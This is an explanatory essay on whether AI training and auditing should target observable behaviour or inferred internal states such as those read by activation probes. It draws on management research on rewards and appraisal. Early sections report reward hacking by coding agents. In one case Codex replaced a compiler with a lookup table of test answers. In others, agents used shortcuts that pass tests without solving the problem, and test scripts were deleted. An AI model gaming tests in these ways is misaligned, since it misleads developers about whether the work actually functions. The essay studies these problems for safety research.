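# Observable behaviour and inferred internal states as targets for training and auditing AI

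## What can be observed and what has to be inferred

The observable behaviour of an AI system is anything it says, does or produces that an outsider can record. Its internal states are the beliefs, intentions and attitudes that people ascribe to it, which have to be inferred because nobody can observe them directly. Developers can train and audit a system on either. Behaviour is easier to measure, but many worries about advanced AI, such as that a system might behave well only while someone is testing it, concern internal states.

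A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) that can edit files and run programs. It can produce more code than anyone will read, so developers tend to rely on automated tests to check whether the code works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which checked the required features one at a time. The researchers hid the second set, which combined the same features as a user would, without adding requirements. One task was to build a database that answers queries in SQL, a standard query language. One solution passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its separate routines for joining tables, grouping records and filtering them did not share the information needed for a query that uses all three.

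The record shows that the visible tests passed. We have to infer whether the agent tried to build a working database and fell short, or tried only to satisfy the tests. Zhao and colleagues judged that it had not cheated deliberately, because working through single-feature tests tends to produce single-feature code. They judged that OpenAI's agent, Codex, had cheated deliberately on another task, which was to write a compiler for the C language (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table 2,900 lines long. Its "compiler" only looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

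That table is hard to explain innocently, but the intention behind it is harder to attribute than it seems. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program, which compared attempts by their visible scores, chose the table over the real compiler. The final product therefore depended on both the agent and the rule for choosing between attempts.

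Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Zhao and colleagues measure it as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. The difference is 65 percentage points for the database and 97 for the compiler, so both solutions count as reward hacking on this measure without anyone having to decide what the agent intended.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test files within reach. They found that hidden tests can flag honest solutions and miss shortcuts. Some honest solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because the code was slow or missed an unusual case. Three solutions from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, with shortcuts that do not solve the general problem. The researchers put these shortcuts in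 a grey area because they may be the best effort of an agent that has found no full solution. In six cases Google's Gemini deleted the testing script, which looks like tampering, but its solutions were all correct. The researchers think Gemini had probably learned in training to clean up its own test files. Human reviewers had to examine the suspicious cases.

### How a language model learns from reward

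A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) whenever the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for use, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward, is a number that the training algorithm uses, and the method can work without the model wanting the reward or knowing about it.

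The score can come from people's preferences or from a check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out both in the same notation. For preferences, developers train a second model on human judgements of responses and let it do the scoring. For tasks with checkable answers, the program compares the response with a known answer or, for code, runs unit tests, which are short automated checks of whether the code does what it should. Either way, training looks for the weights θ that make the average reward as large as possible:

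$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response that the model π generates with weights θ, and r is the reward. The reward depends only on the prompt and the response, so two models that give the same response to the same prompt receive the same reward, even if their internal computations differ.

In a toy task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. The reward procedure checks only the last pair. A fully correct answer therefore earns the same reward as an answer that is right only at the end, and the reward does not favour the fully correct one during training. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a similar but messier practical case. Models were asked to write their own kernels, which are small, fast programs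 for graphics chips, but some called ready-made functions from a standard software library instead and passed the unit tests.

In all these cases the test is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. It is also a target, because training or the choice between attempts depends on it.

### Outputs, reasoning text and activations

An audit examines a system, during or after training, for unwanted behaviour or aims. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, for outside verification of developers' claims about safety and security, including company practices. The narrower sense is the one that matters for choosing between behaviour and internal states as targets.

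An auditor can start with the answers a model gives, the files it edits and the commands it runs. These leave a complete record, and the auditor can add to it by changing the input and observing the result. *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking whether coding benchmarks can be trusted, includes a test of this kind. When code seems to treat certain inputs as special cases, the auditor alters one of those inputs slightly and runs the code again. If the code now fails, the auditor learns that the solution does not generalise, without having to form a view of the agent's motives.

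Many recent models write out reasoning text, which Bengio and colleagues call chains of thought, before they answer. An outsider can record this text word for word, so it is observable behaviour like any other output, but people read it for what it might reveal about internal states. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts that coding agents take, with the observable evidence for each. One of them, "evaluator-aware patching", consists of reasoning about hidden tests or the grading system while deciding on the final code. Such reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive, since a careful programmer also thinks about how the tests will run. *TestJack* therefore tells auditors to treat a remark such as "let me just make the test pass" only as supporting evidence of reward hacking, and to look for the primary evidence in the code itself.

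Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of them for every word or word fragment, using the numbers from the layer before. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can save all of them exactly, but people who reach a model only through a company's website usually cannot. Auditors therefore distinguish black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which need access to activations and weights.

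A person can't interpret a list of several thousand activations just by reading it. The most common way to interpret activations is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from them. A researcher collects activations while the model processes, say, true and false statements, labels each set, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations. Alain and Bengio introduced this form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. The method has since moved closer to commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs with classifiers that are themselves language models.

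A probe that classifies well shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, stresses this limit and adds that a probe may succeed by detecting something else that tends to accompany the property.

Steering can test whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. For example, a researcher takes the average activations on prompts that the model refuses to answer and subtracts the average on similar prompts that it does answer, to get a direction associated with refusal. If adding or removing that direction while the model runs changes how often it refuses, the direction influences refusal. The intervention can still disturb several things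 at once, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task or model may not work on another.

### An exact record with an uncertain meaning

A manager who wants to know whether an employee is committed to the job can watch what the employee does, or ask. Answers are also behaviour, and an employee who knows that they count has a reason to give agreeable ones. No employer has a moment-by-moment record of what goes on in an employee's brain, or can change one part of it and observe the effect. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can do both with a neural network.

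Being able to record a model's activations is a real advantage for an auditor, but it is easy to overstate. "The model believes this statement is false" is an interpretation of the activations, and it depends on people's choices about which examples to collect, how to label them, and what to call the resulting classifier. A probe trained on true and false statements might track falsity, or it might equally track how unusual a statement is, if the false examples happened to be odder than the true ones. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after, and the question arises for a probe just as it does for a questionnaire about job satisfaction. An auditor has more ways to test an inference from activations to belief than a manager has to test one from an employee's conduct to their attitude, but it is still an inference.

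Researchers try to infer internal states because behaviour does not always show how a model produces its outputs. Two models that give identical outputs in testing may compute them very differently, one relying on features that hold in general and the other on shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar conditions. More tests will distinguish them only if someone thinks to test the conditions in which the shortcuts fail.

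### Four uses of a measurement

People arguing about "using internal states" often fail to distinguish between practices that differ in what is examined and how the result is used.

| | Reward: training depends on the result | Audit: someone reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable behaviour** | The agent earns a higher reward when its code passes the visible tests | Researchers run hidden tests on the finished code, or read through the agent's actions |
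| **Internal states** | The agent earns a higher reward when a probe finds no sign of deception in its activations | Researchers apply the same probe after training and investigate what it flags |

The two entries in the bottom row may involve the same probe, activations and arithmetic, but they differ in whether the score is used to update the weights. A developer could add the score to the reward or, more directly, include it in the quantity that training minimises, so that the training algorithm can compute which changes to the activations would improve the score. The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes both options and the present convention among developers, which is that training on behaviour is acceptable, training on the chain of thought is bad practice, and hardly anyone trains on internals. Reasoning text belongs in the top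 row because an outsider can record it, but many researchers want to keep it out of the reward, as though it belonged in the bottom row.

The distinction between the columns matters because a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. This is the usual form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, when English schools were judged on how many pupils gained at least a grade C, some concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, whose results could change the count. A higher count was then weaker evidence that pupils in general had learned more.

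Zhao and colleagues think the same law applies to their coding tasks. They tried to improve the target by adding visible tests that combined features, much as the hidden ones did. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The hidden tests stayed informative because neither the agents nor the search program could select for them. They were a held-out measure, one that developers keep out of training so that it can still test the result. Some researchers want to reserve probes for that role.

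Goodhart's law describes a tendency but not its rate, so it cannot be used to predict how quickly a probe would lose its value under training, or whether it would do so faster than a set of unit tests. A probe's accuracy in an audit does not answer this either, because the audited model was not trained against the probe. Researchers need separate evidence that an internal state can be measured and that the measurement stays accurate when used as a training target.

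## How managers have argued over judging conduct, results or attitude

Employers have long had to decide whether to reward staff for what they do, what they achieve or the attitude they seem to have. Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, published one of the best-known articles on the problem in 1975 and updated it in 1995. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research and publications, so a professor who neglects students is responding sensibly to the rewards.

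### An insurance company that rewarded attendance

In one of Kerr's cases, a large insurance company wanted the clerks in one division to pay the right amounts on claims for surgery, and it judged their accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but often kept quiet when they were overpaid. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask took time, and the company also tracked how many claims the clerks paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

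The annual raises did little to discourage this. Up to two "outstanding" workers in each section received 5%, and nearly everyone else received 4%. Workers got 3% only for gross negligence that might have got them dismissed at many other companies. The company was stricter about attendance. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole 4% or 5%.

On a salary of $30,000, the usual raise was $1,200. Outstanding work added $300 to that, and gross negligence reduced it by $300. A third absence cost an ordinary worker $1,200 and an outstanding one $1,500, four or five times the reward for excellence. The incentive to excel was weaker still because few people could get the top raise. If a clerk thought a year of extra effort would bring a one-in-five chance of it, the effort was worth $60 on average.

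Kerr writes that the company hoped for performance, rewarded attendance and got attendance. His own details suggest that it did not fully get attendance either, because it counted absences rather than days, so an absence of ten days counted the same as one of two days. A worker already on a second absence could avoid reaching three by staying at home until the first was more than six months old. Employees with at least 20 years' service could do this while receiving tax-free sickness benefits of 90% of their normal salary.

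Most of Kerr's evidence is cases like this one. He recalls that reviewers of the 1975 article disliked its tone, and that he added some data as part of a compromise to get it published. The data came from a survey that asked employees at a manufacturing company whether they would expect approval or disapproval for various kinds of conduct. A sizeable minority of lower-ranking employees expected approval for always agreeing with the boss, or for setting very easy goals and then meeting them. Kerr used the survey to support an argument about rewarding behaviour, but it measured what employees believed about the rewards, which is an internal state, and those beliefs may have been mistaken.

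### Why both sides can cite Kerr

Kerr advises managers to start by finding out which behaviour their organisations currently reward, and predicts that they will be surprised. Those who think employers should concentrate on conduct can cite this advice, but two of the causes he gives for bad reward systems seem to count against that view. One is fascination with an "objective" criterion. Managers look for simple, countable standards, which may work for highly predictable tasks but elsewhere tend to make people pursue the standard instead of its purpose. The other is overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. Basketball spectators notice scoring more readily than passing, and a university can document publications more easily than teaching.

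These causes are a good argument against counting whatever is easiest to count, but a weaker one for judging attitudes. Passing the ball and teaching well are also behaviour, which an outsider with enough time and knowledge of the work can observe. A manager could therefore respond to Kerr's complaint by observing conduct more carefully. Kerr accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well whatever the rewards, but he calls an employer who benefits from this "only a fortunate bystander", because the reward system did not cause the good behaviour.

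### Traits, behaviours and results

A shop manager appraising a sales assistant could rate a trait, such as helpfulness, on a scale from one to five. She could also rate behaviours, such as whether the assistant finds out what customers need before recommending a product, or look at results, such as the value of the assistant's sales. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on appraisal and merit pay, finds problems with all three approaches.

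Results are often the easiest to count, but they depend on things the employee does not control. An assistant in a busy branch will sell more than an equally good one in a quiet branch. The National Research Council considers this a particular problem for managers, whose results depend heavily on conditions around them. Managers' behaviour is also hard to judge, because much of what makes them effective is not directly observable. Traits apply to almost any job, and managers readily accept them as a basis for appraisal. Measurement specialists like them less, because traits are hard to observe or verify and are not closely tied to what a particular job requires.

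On the usual trait scale, the rater marks a point on a line, with only numbers or a few adjectives for guidance. Over several decades, researchers found that supervisors using such scales tended to rate people too generously or give everyone similar marks, and that two supervisors could rate the same employee differently. Many scholars blamed the lack of guidance, since supervisors may disagree about what "good leadership" means.

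Psychologists introduced behaviourally anchored rating scales in 1963 to try to solve this problem. Developers first collect critical incidents, which are reports of someone doing an important part of the job exceptionally well or badly. People who know the work describe the circumstances, what the person did and sometimes what happened as a result. In one project on military officers, researchers analysed more than 3,000 incidents. The developers then sort the incidents by the part of the job they illustrate, and two or three groups of employees review the sorting and judge how effective each behaviour was. The best examples become the anchors of a scale with five to nine points. On a scale for handling complaints, for instance, the anchor near the top might be "finds out what went wrong and rings the customer back the same day", and the one near the bottom might be "tells the customer to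 try another department".

The psychologists Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley were prominent advocates of appraising behaviour. The National Research Council cites their 1977 claim that behaviour-based scales would eliminate unnecessary subjectivity. In their 1981 book, *Increasing Productivity Through Performance Appraisal*, they also argued that feedback on behaviour gives an employee something to act on. An assistant who is told to ring customers back the same day knows what to do differently, which she couldn't work out from a low mark for "initiative".

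American courts have also clearly preferred job-specific appraisals, according to the National Research Council. An employer who has to defend a dismissal can compare a record of missed calls with the job's requirements. A low mark for "attitude" is harder to check and leaves more room for prejudice. But the courts' preference is weak evidence that specific ratings are more accurate, and the Council found little research that directly compares the validity of specific and general ratings.

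Research on scale design only partly supports Latham and Wexley. In a 1982 experiment by Fay and Latham, raters made significantly fewer errors with two behavioural scales than with a trait scale, and untrained raters made one and a half to three times as many errors as trained ones. Several reviews, however, concluded that the type of scale makes very little difference as long as its dimensions and anchors are clear. The National Research Council warns that some of the studies behind this conclusion used the same procedure to develop the dimensions for every scale they compared, so they tested little more than different ways of presenting the same content. These studies do not show that a vague trait scale works as well as a carefully developed behavioural one.

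### What a supervisor remembers

The National Research Council rejects the usual division of performance measures into objective and subjective. It calls this "a false distinction" that can lead people to trust objective measures too much and subjective ones too little. Even in the most routine job, someone has to decide which parts of the work matter and how well the employee has done them. An army mechanic and a car dealership mechanic might repair the same engine equally well, but the army would also judge the soldier's "military bearing".

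An accurate count can still measure the wrong thing. During the Second World War, American military psychologists used a test to select pilots, navigators and bombardiers. High scorers did best in technical training, so the test appeared to work. But after several years of disappointing bombing runs, a follow-up study found that bombardiers' scores did not correlate with their success in hitting the target. The psychologists had checked the test against success in training, although the military needed people who could hit targets.

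Supervisors' ratings also correspond only loosely to the same workers' countable results. The National Research Council cites an analysis of 23 studies, covering 3,178 workers, in which the average correlation between the two was 0.27. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) An employer therefore cannot simply substitute one for the other, though the correlation does not show which is better. Some of the studies may also have compared ratings of one part of a job with results from another.

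Another problem is that supervisors may not think about employees in terms of behaviour at all. In 1987 the psychologist Walter Borman studied supervisors' own ideas of good performance and found six main dimensions: initiative and hard work, maturity and responsibility, organisation, technical proficiency, assertive leadership and supportive leadership. Most of these are closer to broad traits than to specific actions.

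The National Research Council describes how a supervisor's impression of an employee could affect an appraisal. He sees her do various things over the year, forms an impression that she is conscientious, and remembers the impression better than the events behind it. When a form asks how often she checks her figures, he may work out an answer from the impression, in which case he is reporting his judgement of her character as if it were her behaviour. Research on "halo error", the tendency to give someone similar marks on supposedly separate qualities, fits this account. Raters mostly fail to distinguish between different aspects of performance, and their specific ratings add relatively little information to their overall opinion.

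Borman's finding weakens the case for behaviour forms, but it doesn't show that trait ratings are accurate. The National Research Council discusses a 1971 study of middle managers in which raters were more consistent about personal traits than about job functions such as planning, but their trait ratings also showed more halo. Several people can agree about someone's character because they share the same bias. The difficulty lies in the supervisor's memory, so it affects a written record of events much less. An auditor who scores an AI agent from a general impression of its log could still make the same mistake.

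Ratings also change when decisions depend on them. The National Research Council reviewed studies that compared ratings used for pay or promotion with ratings that only researchers or the employees would see. The most common finding was that supervisors were more generous when the ratings counted, though some studies found no difference. In interviews in the US Navy, most raters said they considered the consequences of a mark before filling in the form. They then gave the marks most likely to produce the outcome they wanted, such as promotion for a deserving subordinate, whether or not those marks matched their opinion of the person's current performance.

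Some designers tried to prevent this by hiding the scoring from the supervisor, much as the researchers in the previous section hid tests from coding agents. On a forced-choice form, the supervisor sees three or four equally flattering descriptions and picks the one that fits the employee best. Someone else then calculates the score, using values the supervisor has not seen.

In one of Kerr's examples, the person making the judgement had a financial interest in it. Courts in Broward County, Florida, appointed experts to decide whether elderly or disabled people were mentally competent. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent, although the examination was the same. Of 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 led to a verdict of incapacity. Kerr does not say how many of these people really were incapacitated, so we cannot tell from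 these figures how much the fees affected the verdicts. The case still illustrates a second way for a measure to go wrong as a target, because the examiners, rather than the people they examined, had a reason to distort the result.

### Whether an employer may judge character

The influential management writer Peter Drucker thought that employers should leave attitudes alone even if they could measure them accurately. In the revised edition of *Management* (2008), Drucker and Maciariello write that an employer "has no business with a subordinate's personality". They describe employment as a contract for specific performance and say that an employee owes the employer nothing beyond it, including loyalty, love or attitudes. They consider it immoral to demand more, as well as an intrusion on privacy and an abuse of power.

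Drucker also objects on practical grounds that people's personalities have settled by the time they start work, so attempts to change them will fail. He argues that employers should help people use the strengths they already have, and seek only changes in behaviour that are likely to make them more effective.

Later in the same book, Drucker and Maciariello insist that integrity is an "absolute requirement" for managers. They argue that a manager who lacks it, however brilliant or successful, destroys people and performance. This is surprising because integrity is a matter of character, which they had said employers should leave alone.

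The two positions are easier to reconcile if selecting people is different from changing them. Drucker thinks managers either bring integrity to the job or never have it, so he wants employers to look for it when they appoint someone and has no plan for teaching it. He also wants promotions to depend on a factual record of performance, never on opinions about a person's potential. Even so, an employer who selects for integrity has to infer an internal state. Drucker admits integrity is hard to define and lists signs that someone lacks it. Some, such as setting low standards for one's own work, are fairly easy to observe, but others, such as being afraid of strong subordinates, require a judgement about why someone behaves as they do.

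He is confident that this judgement is possible, because colleagues and especially subordinates know within a few weeks whether a manager has integrity. Drucker and Maciariello offer no study to support this claim. It is more plausible for subordinates, who see a manager every day, than for the senior people who decide on promotions. An ambitious manager has every reason to impress those senior people.

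Drucker largely agrees with Kerr about the effects of rewards. If a company tells its supervisors to practise good human relations but always promotes the ones with neat paperwork, Drucker and Maciariello expect it to get neat paperwork. Employees learn what an organisation values much more from whom it hires, promotes and dismisses than from what its leaders say.

### When part of the job cannot be measured

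Many people took Kerr's article as a reason to design better incentive schemes. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, replies that researchers in accounting and management control took this too far. They increasingly reduced the reward system to incentive pay, ignored the other ways companies influence behaviour, and wrote as though measuring and paying for the right thing were enough to get it. Manzoni argues that reward systems inevitably involve subjective judgement. He also draws on economics and psychology to suggest that relying heavily on incentives may be self-fulfilling. For example, if a company treats its staff as if they work only for bonuses, they may start to behave that way, and the company will then seem to need the bonuses.

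The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already shown in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, that bonuses can do harm even when staff respond to them quite rationally. They considered an employee who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. A familiar example is a teacher who prepares pupils for a test and also teaches them to reason in ways that the test does not cover. In a simple version of the model, the teacher chooses the hours t₁ for test preparation and t₂ for reasoning that make this quantity as large as possible:

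$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Here α₁ and α₂ are the extra pay that an hour on each task brings, and C is the burden of the total hours on the teacher, in effort and lost leisure. A fixed salary does not appear because it is the same however the teacher spends the time. The burden depends only on the total, so moving an hour from one task to the other does not change it. She will therefore work on both tasks only if α₁ and α₂ are equal. The school cannot measure reasoning, so α₂ is zero, and any bonus for test scores, however small, will draw all her effort into test preparation.

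Suppose the teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week on preparation without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides them, and that the value of her work is the hours on test preparation multiplied by the hours on reasoning. On a fixed salary, she can split the time equally, as the school asks, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25. When the school introduces a bonus for test scores, she moves all ten hours to test preparation and adds two more, because the extra time now pays. The value falls to 12 × 0 = 0, although the hours on the measured task have more than doubled and test scores have probably risen.

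Multiplying the hours is an extreme assumption, since it makes test preparation worthless without some teaching of reasoning. Holmström and Milgrom's starkest result, that the employer should pay a fixed salary and no bonus, depends on the unmeasured task being essential in this way and on the employee being willing to do some work without a bonus. If the teacher would otherwise do nothing, a bonus that produces only test preparation may be better than none. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can help both. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested that an employer could give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone on a fixed salary.

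Real appraisals show some evidence of the same effect. The National Research Council cites findings that including countable measures can lead to too much emphasis on concrete parts of the job and too little on parts that are harder to quantify or slower to show results, such as developing subordinates.

This does not imply that an employer should reward attitudes. In the example, the fixed salary works because the teacher is already willing to spend ten hours a week on preparation. That willingness is an assumption of the model, and the school never has to measure it. If the school began to pay teachers for seeming dedicated, it would add another measured task, and teachers could spend time appearing dedicated instead of teaching.

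William Ouchi, an American professor of management, made a stronger case for relying on what employees value. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), he argued that the right form of control depends on whether managers can measure the output and whether they understand how the work produces it. Each combination suits a different approach, which he illustrated with an example:

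| | Managers can measure the output | Managers cannot measure the output well |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand how the work produces it** | Check either conduct or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Check conduct (a tin-can factory) |
| **They do not fully understand how the work produces it** | Check output (a women's boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

The head of a research laboratory can't write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and so can't check whether scientists follow them. Counting discoveries doesn't work well either, because the value of a result may take years to become clear. Ouchi thought that such an organisation has to choose its members carefully and train them in its values for a long time, until they largely share its goals. He called this "clan" control. It is expensive, because selection and training take time and the organisation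 loses its investment when people leave, but it requires much less supervision.

Clan control requires managers to judge whether people have taken on the organisation's values, in settings where this is hardest to check. It does not require them to score attitudes each year and base pay on the scores, nor did Ouchi propose this. In the tin-can factory, a manager who wrongly thinks a worker is committed will eventually see the mistake in the worker's conduct. The head of the laboratory cannot check in this way, and may spend years employing a scientist who has only learned to talk like the others.

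## What workplace studies found when attitudes were measured

In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. He expected many hotels and restaurants to turn them away because prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, but only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

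Anyone relying on the questionnaire would have predicted almost the opposite of what happened. But the comparison is loose, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and the letter asked about Chinese people in general, while the receptionist met two particular travellers with a white American. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that psychologists have misread the study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he complained that questionnaires do not measure it. On that reading, he had found a problem of construct validity.

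People's questionnaire answers can also be more favourable than their later behaviour. The psychologist Kruglanski describes a study by Linn, who asked white women whether they would agree to be photographed with a Black man if the picture were widely distributed. When the women later received what looked like a real request, 59% responded differently from their earlier answers. The discrepancy was largest among those who had given the more favourable answers.

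In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies of this kind. The correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. He concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related to them. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, write that his review caused "a real fracas among scholars".

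### Asking about the right thing

The most successful reply was Ajzen and Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977). They pointed out that every action is of a particular kind and has a target, a context and a time, and that an attitude can be general or specific in each of these respects. In the published studies, they found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched at least in target and kind of action. An employee's opinion of her company is therefore a poor guide to whether she will stay late on Thursday to finish a report, and her opinion of staying late to finish reports should be a better one.

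In a 1979 study, Davidson and Jaccard followed a group of married women for two years to see whether they used the contraceptive pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with pill use. The correlation was 0.32 for their attitude to the pill, 0.53 for their attitude to using it, and 0.57 for their attitude to using it in the next two years.

According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a later review, general attitudes correlate well with how someone behaves across many occasions, but not with single acts. This is a real answer to Wicker, but it limits the use of attitudes to predict conduct. The most accurate question in the contraception study was close to asking the women what they planned to do. An employer worried about how someone will behave in an unforeseen situation can't write such a specific question, and has to rely on a general one.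 Another review, *Attitudes and behavior*, concluded that the correlations were large enough to show that attitudes matter, but too small for answers about attitudes to replace measures of behaviour.

### Job satisfaction and job performance

The largest body of workplace evidence concerns job satisfaction. *The Job Satisfaction-Job Performance Relationship* (Judge, Thoresen and colleagues, 2001) combined 312 samples covering about 54,000 employees. In most of the studies, researchers asked employees how satisfied they were and compared the answers with their performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. The average correlation was 0.18.

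The figure that people usually quote from this study is 0.30, which includes a correction for measurement error. If employees would answer differently next week, or a second supervisor would give different ratings, the observed correlation will be smaller than the one between satisfaction and performance themselves. Judge and colleagues estimated the average reliability of the measures, where 1 would mean no error, as 0.74 for satisfaction and 0.52 for performance. Dividing by the square roots of both gives roughly their result:

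$$\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{0.74}\times\sqrt{0.52}} \approx 0.29$$

They corrected each study separately, which accounts for the small difference. The correction is reasonable if the question is how satisfaction relates to performance, but it is too large for an employer who wants to use a survey. The employer has only the survey answers, including their errors, so the correction should remove only the error in the performance ratings. That gives 0.18 ÷ 0.72, or 0.25. Some psychologists would correct even less. Murphy and DeShon argued in 2000 that it is wrong to treat all disagreement between two supervisors as error, because they may disagree for good reasons, such as seeing different parts of the work.

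Before 2001 most psychologists thought the relationship between job satisfaction and performance was negligible, largely because Iaffaldano and Muchinsky had estimated a corrected correlation of 0.17 in 1985. They had averaged correlations for separate aspects of satisfaction, such as pay, promotion and co-workers. Judge and colleagues went back to the same studies and combined the aspects into one overall score, which raised the corrected correlation to 0.25. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect this, since overall performance is a general kind of behaviour and satisfaction with pay is a specific attitude. A different method of estimating the reliability of ratings raised the correlation to 0.33.

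The correlation also varies widely around the average. Judge and colleagues estimated that the middle 80% of true correlations lay between 0.03 and 0.57. The corrected correlation was 0.52 in highly complex jobs and 0.29 in simpler ones. They suggest that people in complex jobs have more freedom in how they work, so their attitudes can affect what they do more. Only 24 samples involved highly complex jobs, so the 0.52 estimate is less certain than the overall one.

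The correlation also does not show that satisfaction makes employees work better. People who do well may get rewards that make them happier. Of the five studies Judge and colleagues found that had tested both directions, four suggested that performance affects satisfaction and two suggested that satisfaction affects performance. A third factor may also produce both. In one study, satisfaction and performance correlated at 0.27, but the relation disappeared once the researchers took account of how valued employees felt at work. The corrected correlation was 0.23 in studies that followed employees over time and 0.31 in studies that measured everything at once. *Specification of the 'Happy-Productive-Worker' thesis* (Gaucher, 2024) lists a later study from Italy, in which the satisfaction of 1,004 white-collar postal workers correlated only 0.09 and 0.13 with the ratings their superiors gave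 them at the next stage of the study.

### Supervisors' ratings and countable output

More than 80% of Judge and colleagues' samples used supervisors' ratings, so the studies mostly compared an employee's reported attitude with a supervisor's judgement of the employee. The data give only limited support to the suspicion that cheerful employees get better ratings without doing better work. In the 34 samples that used objective records, such as sales or output, the corrected correlation was 0.26, not significantly below the 0.30 for ratings.

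Ratings and records are still different measures. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer and colleagues, 1995) combined studies that had both for the same employees. The average correlation was 0.39 after corrections, higher than the uncorrected 0.27 in an analysis the National Research Council cited in 1991. Ratings and records agreed much better when they covered the same thing, such as when a supervisor rated how much an employee produced and the company also counted it. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from comparing different parts of the job.

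Measures of performance generally can't be checked against an ultimate standard. Psychologists call this the criterion problem, and a paper in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) discusses it. Attitude surveys have this problem twice, because researchers must decide what counts as the attitude and what counts as the good conduct it should predict.

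### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one employee

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For 0.3 this is 9%, which leaves 91% to everything else. An easier way to see what it means is to pick two employees at random and guess that the more satisfied one performs better. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance of being right is

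$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0.3 this comes to 60%, against 50% for tossing a coin. For the uncorrected 0.18 it is 56%. A manager who used satisfaction scores to decide which of two people deserved a raise would get it wrong about four times in ten.

The correlation still has some value. Judge and colleagues point out that it is close to those for methods employers commonly use, such as structured interviews (0.31) and tests of conscientiousness (0.23). A company that hires hundreds of people gains something from being right 60% of the time, because the small advantage adds up. But each person bears the full consequences of a mistake about them, so a measure can be good enough for a policy and still be unfair as the sole basis for a decision about one person.

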